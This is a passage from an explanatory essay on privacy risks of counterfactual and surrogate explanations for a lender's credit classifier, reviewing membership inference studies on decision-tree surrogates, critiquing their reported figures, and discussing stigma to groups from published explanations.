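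A shared direction can reveal the relative sizes of a linear classifier's weights under the same conditions as a local counterfactual. Anyone can read a published direction, whereas a local counterfactual usually reaches only one applicant. But "earn £15,000 more" reveals less about the lender's rule than Ruth's and Carol's letters do together, because it doesn't mention debt.

Oksuz and colleagues treat a published global explanation as a separate route for attacks. A lender can limit how many local explanations each applicant requests, but it can't limit access to a published document that anyone can copy. They recommend evaluating the privacy risk before publishing the explanation, because the lender can't take it back.

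### Attacks on global surrogate models

The closest experimental evidence comes from studies of surrogate models, which are simple classifiers with readable rules, trained to imitate a complicated one. *Evaluating the privacy exposure of interpretable global explainers* (Naretto, Monreale and Giannotti, 2022) concluded that global surrogates based on decision trees increase privacy exposure. The same researchers extended the experiments to more attacks and to local explanations in *Evaluating the Privacy Exposure of Interpretable Global and Local Explainers* (2025).

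They trained random forests and neural networks on the Adult data, a dataset of 150,000 bank customers and an artificial dataset. For each classifier, a method called TREPAN built one decision tree, using an enlarged version of the original training data that the classifier had labelled. The researchers then ran three membership inference attacks on both the classifier and the tree:

- The confidence attack uses the probabilities that a model gives for each class.
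- The label-only attack uses only the model's decisions. It makes 1,000 small changes to a record and measures how often the decision stays the same, on the assumption that decisions about training records are more stable.
- The agnostic attack works in the same way, but doesn't need statistics about the training data.

In the harder of two settings, the attacker knew only how many features the data had and had to generate random records to prepare the attack. These are the results on Adult in that setting:

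| Classifier | Attack | Training records found, classifier | Training records found, tree | Correct flags, classifier | Correct flags, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Confidence | 36% | 77% | 77% | 79% |
| Random forest | Label-only | 35% | 80% | 77% | 79% |
| Random forest | Agnostic | 78% | 82% | 78% | 77% |
| Neural network | Confidence | 32% | 76% | 70% | 78% |
| Neural network | Label-only | 52% | 66% | 77% | 68% |
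| Neural network | Agnostic | 52% | 77% | 81% | 77% |

Every attack found more training records through the tree than through the original classifier. The other datasets mostly followed the same pattern. One exception was the neural network on the artificial data, where an attacker with similar data found 90% of training records through the classifier and 83% through the tree.

Naretto and colleagues also built local surrogates around individual records and combined attacks on all of them. They conclude that the local surrogates exposed people about as much as the original classifier did, or less. In a separate test, adding local surrogates improved the attack until there were about 80, after which it levelled off. The global explanation was riskier in these findings, which is the reverse of the privacy ratings by Furman and colleagues.

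However, finding more training records is not enough to show that an attack is better, since an attacker could find all of them by flagging everyone. Naretto and colleagues do not report false positive rates. These can be calculated from the published figures, but only by assuming what share of the tested records came from the training data. The next table does this for the confidence attack on the random forest, which found 36% of training records through the classifier and 77% through the tree:

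| Assumed share from the training data | Outsiders wrongly flagged, classifier | Outsiders wrongly flagged, tree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11% | 20% |
| 80% | 43% | 82% |

If 50% of the tested records came from the training data, both attacks worked, and the attack on the tree was clearly stronger. If 80% did, both attacks flagged outsiders more often than training records, so neither detected membership. In most rows of the results, about 78% of the flags are correct, even though the share of training records found varies from 32% to 82%. Random flagging would produce this pattern if about 78% of the tested records came from the training data.

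The published results also contain errors. For one attack on the bank data, the paper reports a precision of 0.10, a recall of 0.74 and an F1 score of 0.77, but that precision and recall give an F1 score of about 0.18. The experiments are therefore a reason to test global explanations for leakage, but weak evidence of its size.

*Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of the wider literature, adds that the attacks worked better on surrogates of overfitted classifiers, which have learned peculiarities of their training data. A lender could reduce this risk by training a classifier that performs about as well on new applicants as on the training data.

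The results apply better to some counterfactual summaries than to others. A surrogate tree gives a decision for any record, so an attacker can query it without limit, and its rules come directly from the training data. T-CREx is the most similar counterfactual method because it also trains trees to imitate the classifier and provides rules for different regions of the data. A list of four actions is much less similar because an action such as "earn £15,000 more" doesn't give an attacker a decision about anyone. The lender may also calculate its actions from new applicants' records, which were not in the training data.

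### The lack of direct tests

Oksuz and colleagues review no attacks on group-wise or global counterfactuals. The studies they review that involve counterfactuals all use local ones. They classify only the study of global surrogates as an attack on a published global explanation. No direct attack on a shared counterfactual appears to have been published elsewhere either, so the "minimal" rating is inferred from how these explanations combine people's records.

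The attack by Babaei and colleagues on a collection of local counterfactuals gives some indirect support for the rating. On ACS Income, their largest dataset, the attack identified 1.1% of training records from 500 counterfactuals and 1.6% from 10,000, while wrongly flagging 1% of records outside the training set. A short list of actions contains far less information than 10,000 altered records, so it would probably reveal little about membership in a training set of that size. The attack worked better on smaller datasets and on people close to the decision boundary, so a small lender has less reason to be confident.

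Researchers could test privacy directly by training many classifiers with and without a particular person's record, producing a shared explanation for each, and measuring how often an attacker could tell which classifiers had used the record. The test should include groups of different sizes and people with unusual records. Researchers would need a second test for the refused people whose records determine the groups and actions, because a shared explanation can expose them even if they were never in the training data.

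### Harm to a group

A published explanation can harm people without revealing anyone's record. Suppose a lender reports that refused applicants from one district typically need to repay £8,000 to be approved, compared with £2,000 elsewhere. Landlords and employers might then treat everyone from the district as unreliable, including people who never applied for a loan. Differential privacy doesn't prevent this, because it is designed to preserve patterns that don't depend on any one person.

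Naretto and colleagues mention a related attack, property inference, which uncovers facts about the training data as a whole, such as the ratio of women to men. A group-wise explanation that gives the size of each group may reveal such facts directly.

Readers can also misinterpret a difference between groups. The district's residents may need to repay more because the classifier discriminates against them, rather than because they are less likely to repay a loan. Keeping the figures secret would protect the residents from stigma but also make it harder for them to challenge the lender.

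Adding noise doesn't resolve this conflict for small minorities. With ε = 1, the noise added to the effectiveness for a group of ten exceeds 20 percentage points about 14% of the time, which is enough to hide a serious disparity or create a false one. The lender could instead give exact figures to a regulator in confidence and publish noisy figures only for large groups.
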